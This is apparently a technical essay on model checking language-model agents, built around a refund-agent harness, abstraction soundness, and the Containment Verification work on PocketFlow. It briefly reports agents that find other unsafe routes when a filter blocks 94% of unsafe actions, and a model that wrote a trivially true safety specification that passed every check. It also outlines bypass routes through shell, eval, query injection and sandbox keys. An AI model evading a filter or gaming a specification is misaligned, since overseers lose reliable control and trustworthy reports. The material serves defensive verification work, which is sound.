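# Abstracting Free-Text Language Model Outputs into Finite Action Alphabets for Model Checking

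## What must be finite before a language-model agent can be model checked?

Model checking is a method for finding out whether a system can ever break a stated rule. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France founded the field independently in 1981. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states with the possible moves between them, and writes the rule as a logical formula. A program called a model checker then visits every state the system can reach. If the rule can fail, the method also produces a counterexample, an execution that shows where the fault comes from (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, *Model Checking*, 2009).

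A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (a neural network that generates text) selects the next action, such as querying a database, sending an email or paying out money. The language model can answer any prompt with any string, and no program can visit every string. Before model checking the agent, the verifier (the person who builds and checks the finite model) therefore has to work out which parts of the agent are already finite and which need a finite substitute.

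### The agent loop

Most agents run the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the language model. The reply either contains a tool call, which is a request to run a named operation, or is a plain message to the user. The program runs any tool the model calls, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until a plain message ends the turn.

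Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a contract in which the language model emits a structured request and leaves all execution to somebody else's code. The sample reply in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* contains a sentence of prose and then a block with an identifier, the tool name `get_weather` and an input giving San Francisco as the location. The developer's code reads those three fields and runs the `get_weather` function. The whole reply, including the prose, is a concrete output, meaning the actual string or structured object that the language model returns on one call.

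Developers call the ordinary program around the language model the harness. It parses the model's output, runs the tools and determines what happens next. *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026) places the boundary between model and harness where non-deterministic output enters deterministic code. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the harness controls what input the language model receives, what it can do, how state persists between steps and how errors become visible.

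Take a refund agent for an online shop, with four tools:

- `lookup_order(order_id)` returns the details of an order.
- `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` pays money back to the customer.
- `send_email(to, body)` sends a message.
- `ask_human(question)` puts a question to an employee, who answers yes or no.

The harness rejects a refund above 100 unless a human has approved, and it clears the approval after each refund. It stops the run after three malformed outputs, meaning replies it cannot parse into any permitted action. The verifier checks whether the shop can ever pay a refund above 100 without approval.

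These limits follow common advice. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight, and recommends a cap on retries. Real harnesses, though, often tie each approval to a particular call. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, for example, the harness holds a sensitive call until somebody approves or rejects it. The refund agent keeps only a yes-or-no flag, which makes it simpler to check but somewhat easier to get wrong.

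### Two sources of infinity

One source is the set of concrete outputs. `issue_refund` takes a number, `send_email` takes a body of any length, and the language model can wrap either call in any amount of prose. The set is technically finite because every language model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (word fragments) it can handle in one call, but it is still too large for this limit to help in practice. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of verification methods, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) put the vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens, so a reply of only 20 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms. They conclude that exhaustive checking with one branch per token is computationally infeasible.

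The other source is memory, because each pass round the loop adds the reply and the tool's result to the prompt, so the agent's state grows with every step. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the conversation passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. This keeps the prompt inside the context window but doesn't limit what the text can contain, and files and databases have no context window to limit their size.

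Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, work out what memory costs the verifier. They treat an agent as a controller that draws its actions from a finite alphabet, and they show that the controller is a finite-state machine only if everything it carries from one step to the next has a fixed bound. Their example is a flight-booking agent in three designs. One stores a destination, a date and a budget, each from a finite list, and a checker can compute how likely that agent is to book without the user's confirmation. Another writes notes and files without limit and rereads them at will. That gives it the power of a general-purpose computer, and no algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it ever reaches a bad state. (The design in between keeps a stack of unfinished subtasks, and specialised checkers can still handle it.)

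Only the information on which the harness acts has to be finite. When a refund request arrives, the refund agent's harness checks the amount and the approval flag, and ignores any order details and half-written emails in the transcript. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) divides an agent in the same way. It models the harness as a Petri net, a diagram in which marks move between places as actions occur, and leaves the conversation history outside the net. For example, the net can include the class of an incoming email without its text, and it represents approvals and budgets as marks that actions use up. This model would fail if the harness searched old messages for the word "approved", because the harness's behaviour would then depend on text that the model leaves out.

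### An exact harness and a free language model

The agent's harness and its language model need different treatment. The harness is code that an engineer can read, and it does the same thing whenever its input and stored values are the same. The verifier can therefore copy its logic exactly, at least as far as the rule depends on it. Nobody has a comparable description of the language model. Its output depends on billions of weights, the entire prompt and usually random sampling, and a new model version or a hostile email in the prompt can change it.

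The verifier replaces the language model with a free choice. An abstraction function first assigns every concrete output to one of finitely many classes. Each class has a symbol, and these symbols form the action alphabet; eight are enough for the refund agent. The finite model then allows any symbol at any call, whatever the prompt contained. This assumption is the arbitrary model. Verification languages use the word "havoc" for it, and Dantas and colleagues describe a non-deterministic oracle embedded in a state machine. Done properly, the replacement gives an over-approximation, a finite model that has every behaviour of the real agent and possibly more.

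The verifier can also drop the transcript without missing any behaviour. The harness does not read old text, so that text can affect the future only through the language model's next reply, and the finite model's free choice already allows every reply.

Engineers used this division long before language models. Wayne's *Modeling Adversaries with TLA+* separates the machine, which the engineer controls, from the world, which the engineer does not. In the example, the machine moves a number towards a target range, and the world may set the number to any value at any moment. Nobody can guarantee that the number will stay in the range, but Wayne can check that none of the machine's own steps pushes it out. The refund rule has the same form. The agent breaks it only if the harness pays a refund of 5,000 without approval, no matter how often the language model requests one.

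*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that, in its own architecture, the declared rules hold whatever the agents propose. The proof covers bad proposals from any cause, including hallucinations, tool errors, injected instructions, and deliberate attacks.

The finite model must also let some things inside or next to the harness vary freely. These include the employee's answer and the data that `lookup_order` returns, because the verifier controls neither. They also include the result of any guardrail that runs a language model. For example, a guardrail in OpenAI's documentation uses a second agent to check whether the user wants help with mathematics homework, and a faithful finite model must allow that check to pass or fail on any input.

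In exchange, the arbitrary model leaves out probabilities, so the verifier can check only whether an agent can enter an unsafe state. Koohestani and colleagues keep the probabilities and can ask how likely the agent is to enter one.

### The refund agent as a transition system

A model checker needs its subject in the form of a transition system. The version that Dantas and colleagues give, a Kripke structure, has four parts, M = (S, S₀, R, L). S is a finite set of states and S₀ the set of initial ones. R is the transition relation, which lists the states that can follow each state, and L labels each state with the basic facts that are true in it. For the refund agent, three values make up a state:

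| Part of the state | Possible values | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | awaiting model, awaiting human, done | A call to `ask_human` moves the agent to awaiting human, and the answer moves it back. A final message or the third malformed output ends the run. |
| Approval flag | no, yes | The employee's answer sets it. Any paid refund, large or small, resets it to no. |
| Retry count | 0, 1, 2, 3 | Each malformed output adds one. |

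That makes at most 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 states. The run begins in awaiting model, with the flag at no and the count at 0. A call that changes none of the three values, such as an order lookup or a rejected refund, leads back to the same state, and a finished run stays finished. Four of the 24 combinations never occur because the harness ends the run when the count reaches 3, so the agent is never waiting at that count. The state space, the set of states that the finite model can reach, therefore has 20 states.

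The checker explores a model's states by following every transition from the initial state, recording each new state, and repeating the process from those states until it finds no new ones. This search must end if the number of states is finite. *AgentRFC* (2026), which tests communication protocols for agents, uses a checker named TLC in this way. The engineer supplies a formula for the initial states, a formula for the permitted steps, and an invariant, which is a condition that every reachable state must meet. When TLC finds a state that violates the invariant, it returns a minimal trace from the start to that state, and the *AgentRFC* pipeline replays the trace against a live implementation.

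Rules for such systems come in two kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, has a symbol for each idea: **G** ("globally") means always and **F** means eventually. The refund rule is a safety property:

**G** (paid_large → approved)

The formula requires that whenever the harness pays a refund above 100, the approval flag is set to yes. Payment happens between two states, so the verifier labels the transitions here as well as the states, and it checks the flag's value before the harness clears it. If the verifier checked the flag after it was cleared, every legitimate large refund would violate the formula.

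The harness as described satisfies the formula, because no reachable state with the flag at no has a transition that pays more than 100. Now suppose that a programmer had put the approval check into the code for first attempts and forgotten it in the code that handles a reply after a malformed one. The checker would return this counterexample:

1. Awaiting model, flag at no, count 0. The language model returns a malformed output.
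2. Awaiting model, flag at no, count 1. The language model requests a refund above 100, and the harness pays it.

A test suite in which every reply is well formed would never reach the second line.

However, the formula misses some faults. If somebody deleted the line that clears the approval, one yes would cover every later refund, and the formula would still hold because the flag would be yes at each payment. A second formula, which requires the flag to be no directly after any refund, catches the deletion. Neither formula checks whether the employee understood a question that the language model worded. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* excludes faults of this sort from its guarantee, since the system will also enforce a badly specified rule.

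A natural liveness property for the refund agent is that every run ends:

**F** done

This formula fails even for the correct harness. The arbitrary model permits an endless series of `lookup_order` calls, and the limit on malformed outputs never applies because each call is well formed. The counterexample to such a liveness property is an infinite run, which a checker can report as a loop, here a single state that leads back to itself. Wayne's controller fails in the same way. TLC reports a number that alternates between 0 and 1 forever because the world undoes each correction. A cap on the total number of turns, which OpenAI lists among the usual exit conditions, would make the formula true if the harness also set a time limit on the employee's answer. The finite model would then need another counter, which would enlarge its state space. The verifier could instead assume that the language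 model eventually stops calling tools, but the result would then depend on the one component whose behavior the finite model leaves unconstrained.

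## When does a result about the finite model hold for the real agent?

The checker's result for the refund agent concerns a finite model with 20 abstract states. The finite model leaves out the real agent's transcript, its order records and its language model, which can return any string. A result about the finite model holds for the real agent only if the two correspond closely enough. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) gives a sufficient correspondence for hardware designs and other finite-state programs. This correspondence needs only small changes to fit an agent.

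### From strings to symbols

The verifier needs two maps. The output abstraction α maps each string w to a symbol α(w). A bare call to `issue_refund` for 101 and a call for 5,000 that follows two paragraphs of apology both map to `refund_large`. The state abstraction h maps each concrete state of the agent to an abstract state that keeps only the phase, the approval flag and the retry count, so two runs with different transcripts reach the same abstract state whenever those three values match.

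A rule called existential abstraction then determines the steps of the finite model. There is a step from abstract state a to abstract state b on symbol σ if the harness can move from some concrete state s to some concrete state s′ when it receives some string w, where h(s) = a, h(s′) = b and α(w) = σ. One such case is enough, however rare it is. Similarly, an abstract state is initial if any concrete state in its class is initial.

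Suppose the flag is at yes and the language model requests a refund of 150. Normally the harness pays and resets the flag to no. If the order number does not exist, the payment fails and the flag stays at yes. The symbol is `refund_large` in both cases, and the finite model contains no order numbers, so it needs both steps and the checker has to follow both. The finite model therefore has more behaviours than the agent, because it allows the payment to fail for an order that exists.

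Clarke and colleagues call the model with exactly these steps the minimal abstraction. They found that building it often took too much computation, because the construction starts from a full representation of the original system, so they computed a looser model directly from the program text. The looser model has extra steps, but the result still holds as long as no required step is missing. Someone writing the refund model by hand can likewise add a step whenever it is unclear whether the harness can take it.

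### Why a safety result carries over

Take any run of the real agent, with states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and language-model outputs w₀, w₁, w₂, ….

1. The agent starts in s₀, so h(s₀) is an initial state of the finite model.
2. Whenever the agent moves from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ on output wᵢ, the finite model has a step from h(sᵢ) to h(sᵢ₊₁) on the symbol α(wᵢ), by existential abstraction. The sequence h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … is therefore a run of the finite model.
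3. If the real run broke the refund rule at some step, the matching abstract step would carry the same labels and break the rule too.
4. The checker has examined every reachable step of the finite model and found no violation, so the real run contains none.

Clarke and colleagues prove the same thing for a much larger set of properties. They use a temporal logic called CTL\*, in which the path quantifier ∀ means "on every run from here" and ∃ means "on some run from here". Their theorem covers formulas that use only ∀ and apply negation only to basic facts, since negating a ∀ formula would introduce an ∃. If such a formula is true of the finite model, it is also true of the original system.

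The refund agent's formulas, built from **G** and **F**, belong to linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL has no path quantifiers, and a model satisfies an LTL formula only if every run does, so the lecture slides *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* (2022) place LTL in the universal part of CTL\*. Liveness results therefore carry over to the real agent, as safety results do. If the finite model satisfies **F** done, every run of the real agent eventually reaches done. The theorem assumes infinite runs, so Clarke and colleagues add a loop at every terminal state, just as a finished refund run stays finished. If the real harness freezes in the middle of a step, the run stops there, and an "eventually" result doesn't cover it.

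Formulas with ∃ may hold in the finite model but not for the real agent. The finite model contains a run in which the agent asks the employee, gets a yes and pays 5,000. But the real language model may never call `ask_human`, and then no customer with a large claim gets any money. Absence of deadlock has the same problem, since the finite model may have a transition out of a state in which the real system is stuck. Clarke and colleagues advise proving a stronger progress property instead.

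A negative result doesn't carry over either, because the failing run may exist only in the finite model. Clarke and colleagues describe exact abstractions, for which every CTL\* formula is true of the finite model exactly when it is true of the program. These abstractions require the program to treat all values in a class alike, and Clarke and colleagues report that, in their experience, this allows very little simplification. For an agent, an exact model would also require that the real language model can return every symbol at every call, which nobody can currently show.

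### Five conditions

The proof relies on five facts about the agent:

1. Every string has a symbol.
2. Labels do not differ inside a class.
3. The finite model covers every concrete step.
4. The deployed parser, the code that turns the output into structured data, agrees with α.
5. Every effect on the outside world passes through a parsed action.

The refund agent can violate each of them while the checker still reports that all is well.

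Suppose that α has a symbol for each reply with one tool call but none for a reply with two. An employee approves a refund of 150, and the language model then requests refunds of 150 and 5,000 in one reply. The harness checks the approval flag once for the whole reply and pays both, even though the first payment clears the flag. The checker misses this case because α has no symbol for the two-call reply. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) avoids such gaps by mapping each output either to a capability that the agent has declared or to a single catch-all "deny" symbol. In the refund agent, the symbol for malformed output can serve as the catch-all, provided that the harness rejects every reply that α maps to it.

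A verifier who wants a smaller alphabet might put all refunds into one class. The label `paid_large` would then be true of some members, such as a refund of 5,000, and false of others, such as a refund of 40. If the verifier leaves the label off, the checker will pass a harness that pays 5,000 without approval. If the verifier puts it on, the checker will report every unapproved refund of 40 as a violation. In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues therefore require the basic facts in a formula to "respect" the abstraction, which means that each fact is true of all members of a class or of none. The approval rule applies to refunds above 100, so a refund of exactly 100 has to go into the small class.

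Missing steps usually come from a difference between the design and the code. Suppose the deployed code skips the approval check after a malformed reply, as in the earlier counterexample, but the verifier works from a design document in which one function handles every reply. The finite model then has no step that pays 5,000 without approval, so the checker reports that the rule holds even though the shop's software breaks it.

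Parsers differ more often on strange inputs than on ordinary ones. A reply might contain the field `amount` twice, first as 50 and then as 5,000. If α and the approval check both read the first value, but the harness forwards the raw text to a payment service that reads the last, the checker analyzes a small refund while the shop pays a large one. The verifier can prevent this by defining α as the deployed parser followed by a step that classifies its output, and the developer can help by discarding the raw text after parsing. If the payment service receives only the parsed value, a parser that misreads 5,000 as 50 causes a payment of 50, which is a mistake but doesn't break the refund rule.

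Finally, an effect may bypass the harness. For example, an engineer might give the language model a code sandbox hosted by the model's provider and copy the payment service's key into it. Code in the sandbox could then pay refunds without any `issue_refund` call reaching the harness, and even an exact copy of the harness would not help the verifier notice. Metere's only structural assumption about the software around the language model is that it can intercept every tool call before the call reaches anything outside.

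### What the finite model can ignore

The finite model allows every symbol at every call, so the proof doesn't depend on the prompt. One check therefore covers all system prompts, hostile emails and later versions of the language model, as long as the harness stays the same.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) states this formally. It models the AI as any function from the history so far to an action, so the AI's choices can depend on every word of the transcript and follow a plan over many calls. If the AI samples at random, each outcome of the random draws is treated as a separate function. Each function produces some sequence of actions, and the proof covers all sequences.

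The assumption is pessimistic, but there is some evidence that agents look for ways around a restriction. Dantas and colleagues review a study of tool-using agents in which a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. A verifier who tried to predict which symbols the language model would choose could easily have missed those routes.

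Abstracting the text inside a tool call takes more care than abstracting the prompt. α can discard the body of an email if the harness only passes it on for a person to read, but not text that a program will execute, because that text determines the agent's next effect.

The plainest case is a fifth tool, `run_shell(command)`. A single symbol for all shell commands would cover both a command that lists files and one that sends 5,000 through the payment service. A database query can cause the same problem in a tool that looks harmless. If `lookup_order` pastes the order number into the text of a query, the language model can supply an "order number" that contains a second query, which might set the approval flag. (With a parameterised query, the database treats the order number purely as data, so the verifier can ignore its content again.) If the harness uses `eval`, a function that runs a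 string as code, to turn the amount into a number, code hidden in the amount field would run before the harness compared the amount with 100. Even an email body can act like a program if the finance department's mailbox automatically triggers payment for any request in a certain format.

The verifier can keep the finite model sound by letting the shell symbol lead to any state and cause any effect, including a large payment without approval. The refund rule then correctly fails. Moon and Varshney reach the same conclusion about shell and eval tools in general. Developers can get stronger guarantees by exposing a narrower set of actions, but if one tool can do anything, the verifier can guarantee only what the tool itself enforces.

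### What the arbitrary model costs

Extra behaviours produce spurious counterexamples. Suppose the harness also stops paying after three refunds in one run, and the verifier checks this limit without adding the harness's refund counter to the finite model. Each abstract state then stands for some concrete states in which another refund is possible and others in which it isn't. Existential abstraction allows the refund, so the checker reports a run with four refunds, even though the harness correctly blocks the fourth. The verifier has to refine the abstraction by adding the counter and run the check again.

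"Eventually" properties are more fragile. Veith (2012), in *Branching Time Model Checking and Abstraction*, gives the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Merging green and yellow into one state called "go" turns the step from green to yellow into a loop, so the finite model contains a run that leaves red and stays in "go" forever. The claim that the light always turns red again therefore fails in the finite model, although it holds for the real light. The claim that the light never stays red forever holds for both.

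The refund agent's retry count can cause the same problem. To save states, the verifier might merge the counts 0, 1 and 2 into one value, "below the limit". When a malformed output raises the count from 0 to 1, the finite model can then stay at "below the limit". The checker therefore reports a run in which the language model produces malformed output forever, although the real harness stops after the third. Keeping the counts separate removes this run.

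If the harness had no retry limit, no choice of abstract states would remove the run in which the language model returns malformed calls forever. The arbitrary model does not assume that a well-formed call eventually arrives, although an engineer may be confident that one would, and may be right. The endless series of order lookups that violates **F** done is possible for the same reason: the arbitrary model does not assume that the lookups eventually stop. Calling either run spurious would be misleading, because nobody can show that the real language model will never produce it. Metere's method similarly cannot rule out that the language model refuses to act, and it leaves this case to a separate check at the end of the session.

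### *Containment Verification* and PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney apply the arbitrary model to an existing agent framework and prove their result with a verification tool. They compare the approach to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails, so that the safeguard doesn't depend on the controlled system working correctly. Their method covers what they call boundary-enforceable properties, conditions on an action, its arguments, its effect and the state of the system, such as a limit on irreversible payments. It doesn't cover truthfulness, because checking that would require interpreting the text.

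The tool is Dafny, a programming language whose verifier tries to prove that every execution of a program meets the conditions written into it. The Dafny code represents the language model as a method called `GetActionFromLLM`, which has a return type, `Action`, but no body. Because the verifier has no code to inspect, it has to allow every value of that type. *Statements*, a chapter of Dafny's reference manual, similarly defines a havoc assignment as one that assigns an arbitrary but type-correct value. The proof therefore applies only after the model's output has been parsed into an `Action`, and doesn't cover strings that never become one.

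The argument compares two transition systems that take the same actions. The abstract system specifies safe behaviour at the boundary, and the concrete one describes how the framework operates. Every step of either system produces a boundary event, which records the step's effect on the outside world, or no effect if the action was rejected. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the state before the step, the action, the event and the state after it. For the refund agent, Π would require the flag in s to be yes whenever e is a payment above 100.

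The concrete system refines the abstract one under three conditions:

- The two initial states correspond.
- If the systems are in corresponding states and the concrete one takes a step, the abstract one can take a step on the same action, with a corresponding event, to a corresponding state.
- If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the matching concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

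The soundness theorem states that if this refinement holds and the abstract system satisfies its policy for every possible sequence of actions, then the concrete system satisfies its own policy at every step, whatever function chooses the actions. The proof is similar to Clarke, Grumberg and Long's. It replays the actions of a concrete run in the abstract system and matches the two runs step by step, which shows that the concrete run satisfies its policy because the abstract run does. A corollary extends the result to the deployed software if each of the software's external effects corresponds to some event in the concrete system. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity, and it is the same as the fifth condition on the refund agent.

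Moon and Varshney chose PocketFlow as their test case. It is a minimal framework in which a developer describes an agent as a graph. Each node does some work and emits an action, and the edge with the matching label leads to the next node. They verified the loop that follows these edges, for an interface with four action variants. Their policy allows the agent to read files only inside a given workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take at most a fixed number of steps.

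The method was run on two agents built with PocketFlow, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny proved every final obligation, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph. Most of the effort went into writing the specifications and proofs, a task given to a pipeline of Claude models that used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run.

Dafny then compiles the verified loop into Python. The deployed system still relies on parts that are trusted without proof, including the parser that turns raw output into an `Action`, the small amount of code that passes the action to the loop, the policy, and Dafny's verifier and compiler. The proof also doesn't cover concurrency, timing or hardware faults. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled program with a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is useful evidence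 about the compiled loop, but a test that starts with ready-made actions doesn't test the parser.

The most instructive failure concerned the specifications. A language model that can see the code may write a specification that only restates it, so the pipeline normally hides the code from the step that derives the safety property. The pipeline then applies three checks: Dafny must accept the specification's syntax and types, verification must fail when the pipeline empties the proof, and verification must fail when the pipeline inserts a plausible error into the proof.

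For comparison, Moon and Varshney also let the property-writing step see the code. The document agent keeps a list of the documents it has read and may read only those on an allowlist. Their template for safety properties had a field for tool calls but none for documents. With the code hidden, the language model recorded document reads in the tool-call field, so the rule that every recorded call must be on the approved list applied to them. With the code visible, the model left the field empty at every step because document reads did not belong there. The rule then held trivially, since there were no entries to check. Dafny accepted the proof and all three gates passed, although the specification did not restrict which documents the agent could read. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that every safety condition applies to something in at least one reachable state.

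The refund model needs such a check as well. If the verifier never sets the label `paid_large`, the formula **G** (paid_large → approved) is true of every harness. The verifier can catch this mistake by using the checker to test whether some reachable step carries the label. This is an ∃ question, and the answer doesn't carry over to the real agent, but the verifier only needs it to judge whether the finite model makes sense.

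### Deductive proof and model checking

Moon and Varshney used a deductive proof, so they did not have to sort the arguments of actions into classes. A file path can be a string of any length, so even an interface with four variants contains infinitely many actions. A deductive proof covers them all by reasoning about an arbitrary one. For the refund agent, the proof would start with an arbitrary amount and trace the harness's code. If the amount is above 100 and the flag is set to no, the code rejects the request. In every other case, the request doesn't break the rule. These two cases cover all amounts.

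A model checker that visits states one at a time needs a finite action alphabet. Clarke and colleagues similarly limited their programs to finite sets of data values. They wanted their tools to build a new abstraction automatically whenever a user asked for one, and the limit kept that problem decidable.

In return, the model checker needs much less help. A deductive proof about a loop requires an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start, that every step preserves, and that is strong enough to imply the rule. PocketFlow's invariant has five parts, including one that ties the length of the recorded history to the number of steps taken, and a person or a language model has to find them all. When the proof fails, the program may be wrong, or the proof may just be missing an annotation. Moon and Varshney's pipeline has a separate stage to tell these cases apart. A model checker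 computes the reachable states itself, and its counterexamples are runs that the verifier can read.

Deductive proof can handle large production systems if an organisation is willing to invest the time. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how Amazon Web Services spent four years building a new authorization engine in Dafny to replace one that received a billion calls per second. PocketFlow is much smaller, and Moon and Varshney regard frameworks with dozens of action variants as the real engineering test of their approach.

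A verifier can also use both methods on one agent. A deductive proof can show that the finite model covers every step of the harness, for amounts and order numbers of any size. The model checker can then search the finite model for violations of each rule, including the "eventually" rules, which the policy Π cannot express because it checks one step at a time.

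## Which classes of output should the alphabet contain?

The harness's code mostly determines which classes the alphabet needs. If the code handles two replies differently, that is a reason to give them separate symbols. The code usually reads the reply's text, its tool calls, and a field in which the provider (the company that serves the language model) reports why generation stopped.

For the refund agent, the abstraction function α runs the same tests as the harness, in the same order:

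1. If the provider marks the reply as a refusal, the symbol is `refusal`.
2. If generation stopped at a length limit, or for a reason the harness does not recognise, the symbol is `malformed`.
3. If the reply contains no tool call, the symbol is `answer`, unless the text is empty, which makes it `malformed`.
4. If the reply contains several tool calls, an unknown tool name, or arguments that the harness cannot parse, the symbol is `malformed`.
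5. Otherwise the tool gives the symbol: `lookup`, `email` or `ask_human`, and for a refund `refund_small` up to 100 or `refund_large` above it.

Every string gets exactly one symbol, as the soundness proof requires. The order of the tests matters because one reply can fit several descriptions. Suppose a reply contains a complete order lookup but hits the length limit halfway through a refund call. The refund harness tests for the limit before it checks any calls, so the whole reply is `malformed`. A harness that checked the calls first might run the lookup, and α would then have to check them first too.

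| Symbol | What the harness does next |
|---|---|
| `lookup` | Fetches the order and calls the language model again |
| `refund_small` | Pays and resets the approval flag to no |
| `refund_large` | Pays and resets the flag if the flag is yes, otherwise rejects the call |
| `email` | Sends the message and calls the language model again |
| `ask_human` | Waits for the employee's answer |
| `answer` | Sends the text to the customer and ends the run |
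| `refusal` | Passes the case to an employee and ends the run |
| `malformed` | Adds one to the retry count and asks again, or ends the run at the third |

### How a harness recognises each class

Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values for the field `stop_reason`. The value `tool_use` means that the reply contains a call for the harness to run, and `end_turn` means that the language model finished normally and the harness can use the text as a final answer. The example code in Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* instead checks the first part of the reply for a function call. Neither check distinguishes a refund of 40 from a refund of 5,000, so the harness has to read the argument itself to assign it to a category.

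The two providers' examples also handle replies with several calls differently. Anthropic's code runs every call in the reply, whereas a harness that copied Google's code literally would run only the first. A reply that requests two refunds can therefore cause two payments, one payment or, in the refund agent, none. If a harness runs the calls one at a time, in order, and checks approval again before each one, the verifier can treat the reply as several replies in a row, and the alphabet doesn't need a separate symbol for it.

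Refusals arrive as successful responses. Anthropic's safety classifiers return the stop reason `refusal` with HTTP status 200, and Anthropic suggests retrying the request on another of its models. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a separate `refusal` field for the harness to check, because a refusal may not follow the developer's schema. A language model can also decline in ordinary prose, with no field set. The refund harness cannot distinguish "I'm unable to help with that" from any other message, so α has to map it to `answer`.

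Anthropic returns the stop reason `max_tokens` when a reply reaches the developer's token limit. If the reply ends with an unfinished tool call, the harness has to repeat the request with a higher limit. OpenAI marks a truncated response as incomplete and gives the reason. Harnesses that repair broken output need particular care with truncated replies, because if generation stopped partway through a refund amount of 5000, a parser that only adds the missing brackets might read it as 50.

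Malformed output can be harder to notice than a parse error. In *MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL on function-response continuation with large context*, a user of Google's developer forum reported that a Gemini model returned a stop reason for a malformed call with empty text and no call, and the software raised no error. A harness that only looks for a function call would treat this as a final answer and send the customer a blank message. Anthropic's models also sometimes return an empty reply with `end_turn`, typically after a tool result. Resending the same conversation does not help, so Anthropic recommends adding a new user message such as "Please continue".

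Which calls count as malformed also depends on the harness. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) compares two ways of handling a call that breaks the schema: rejecting it, or working out which tool the language model meant and running that. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the success rate was 69 percentage points higher when the harness ran the decoded call. Rejection followed by a retry did better in some other cases, by up to 13 points. The same string can thus belong to `malformed` in one harness and to `refund_small` in another. (Some parsers go further and replace an invalid reply with a default action, which would change α again.)

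The harness identifies unknown tool names by comparing each name with its own list. It needs a similar check for stop reasons, because providers add new ones. The Rust client library documented in *StopReason* converts any unrecognized value to `Other`, which gives the harness a finite list. Strands Agents, a library for building agents, mixes the provider's stop reasons with its own, such as a limit on turns. The harness decides to stop at a turn limit, so in the finite model that stop belongs among the harness's steps and not in the alphabet.

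No test detects a well-formed call with wrong content. If a customer is owed 40 and the language model outputs a call for 90, the harness parses the call, finds the amount below 100 and pays. α maps both this call and the correct one to `refund_small`, so a result about the finite model does not show whether customers get the right amount.

### A payment that repeats

The alphabet should include `refusal` and `malformed`, even though neither requests an action, because these outputs trigger the harness's error-handling code, which developers tend to test least.

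Suppose that one function in the harness runs the requested tool, sends the result to the language model and parses the reply. If parsing fails, the harness calls the function again from the top. The retry then runs the tool a second time. The shop wants a payment only in direct response to a refund request:

**G** (paid → requested)

Here `paid` is true of any step with a payment, and `requested` is true of any step on which the language model returns `refund_small` or `refund_large`. The finite model has to store the last tool call as well, because this harness reuses it. The checker then finds a violation in two steps:

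1. Awaiting model, count 0. The language model returns `refund_small`, and the harness pays 40.
2. Awaiting model, count 0. The language model returns `malformed`, and the harness repeats the function and pays 40 again.

Another malformed output causes a third payment before the retry limit ends the run, so the customer receives 120. The rule on large refunds doesn't catch this, because no single payment exceeds 100.

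Without `malformed` in the alphabet, the second step cannot occur, so the finite model never enters the retry code and the checker reports that every payment follows a request. Omitting `refusal` has the same effect if the developer follows Anthropic's advice to retry on another model but puts that retry in the same function. The developer can fix this by saving the tool's result before calling the language model and repeating only that call.

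### How often the awkward classes occur

Malformed calls are now rare among the stronger models, at least on ordinary tasks. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) gave agents 47 office, shopping and finance tasks with more than 300 tools, and counted a call as a syntactic error if it named a tool that did not exist or broke the schema. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models made between 0 and 0.06 syntactic errors per task, while Llama-3.1-8B made 6.46. Well-formed calls that failed when the software ran them, for example because a user did not exist, were much more common, at 0.31 to 0.91 per task for the GPT, Gemini and Claude models and 0.51 for human volunteers.

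Small changes to the setup can bring malformed calls back. To save tokens, Li and colleagues also ran a version whose prompt described only 30 tools, which a search step had chosen in advance. Syntactic errors rose from zero to 0.55 per task for Gemini 3 Flash and from zero to 0.34 for Claude Opus 4. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), which uses unfamiliar tools, GPT-5 left out a required parameter 8.7 times per problem at one difficulty level, which an engineer would not have expected from the *ComplexMCP* figures for GPT models alone.

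*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) measured invented tool names separately. Ten models each received 60 test prompts through each of two interfaces. They invented a tool 34 times in 600 when they wrote raw JSON, and 3 times in 600 when the provider enforced a schema. The models produced 322 hallucinated calls of all kinds. A harness that only checked permissions executed all of them, and one that also compared each call with the declared tools and parameters executed none. This matters for the refund agent because α may put a call into `malformed` only if the harness rejects it.

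Replies with no tool call are common even where a call is needed. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) report that the share of such replies rose from 8.0% to 19.0% as Alibaba Cloud's engineers gave a model more tools. In *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026), which covers much smaller models, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 failed to start the database-update tool in 88.99% of tasks, while the 32-billion-parameter version started it every time.

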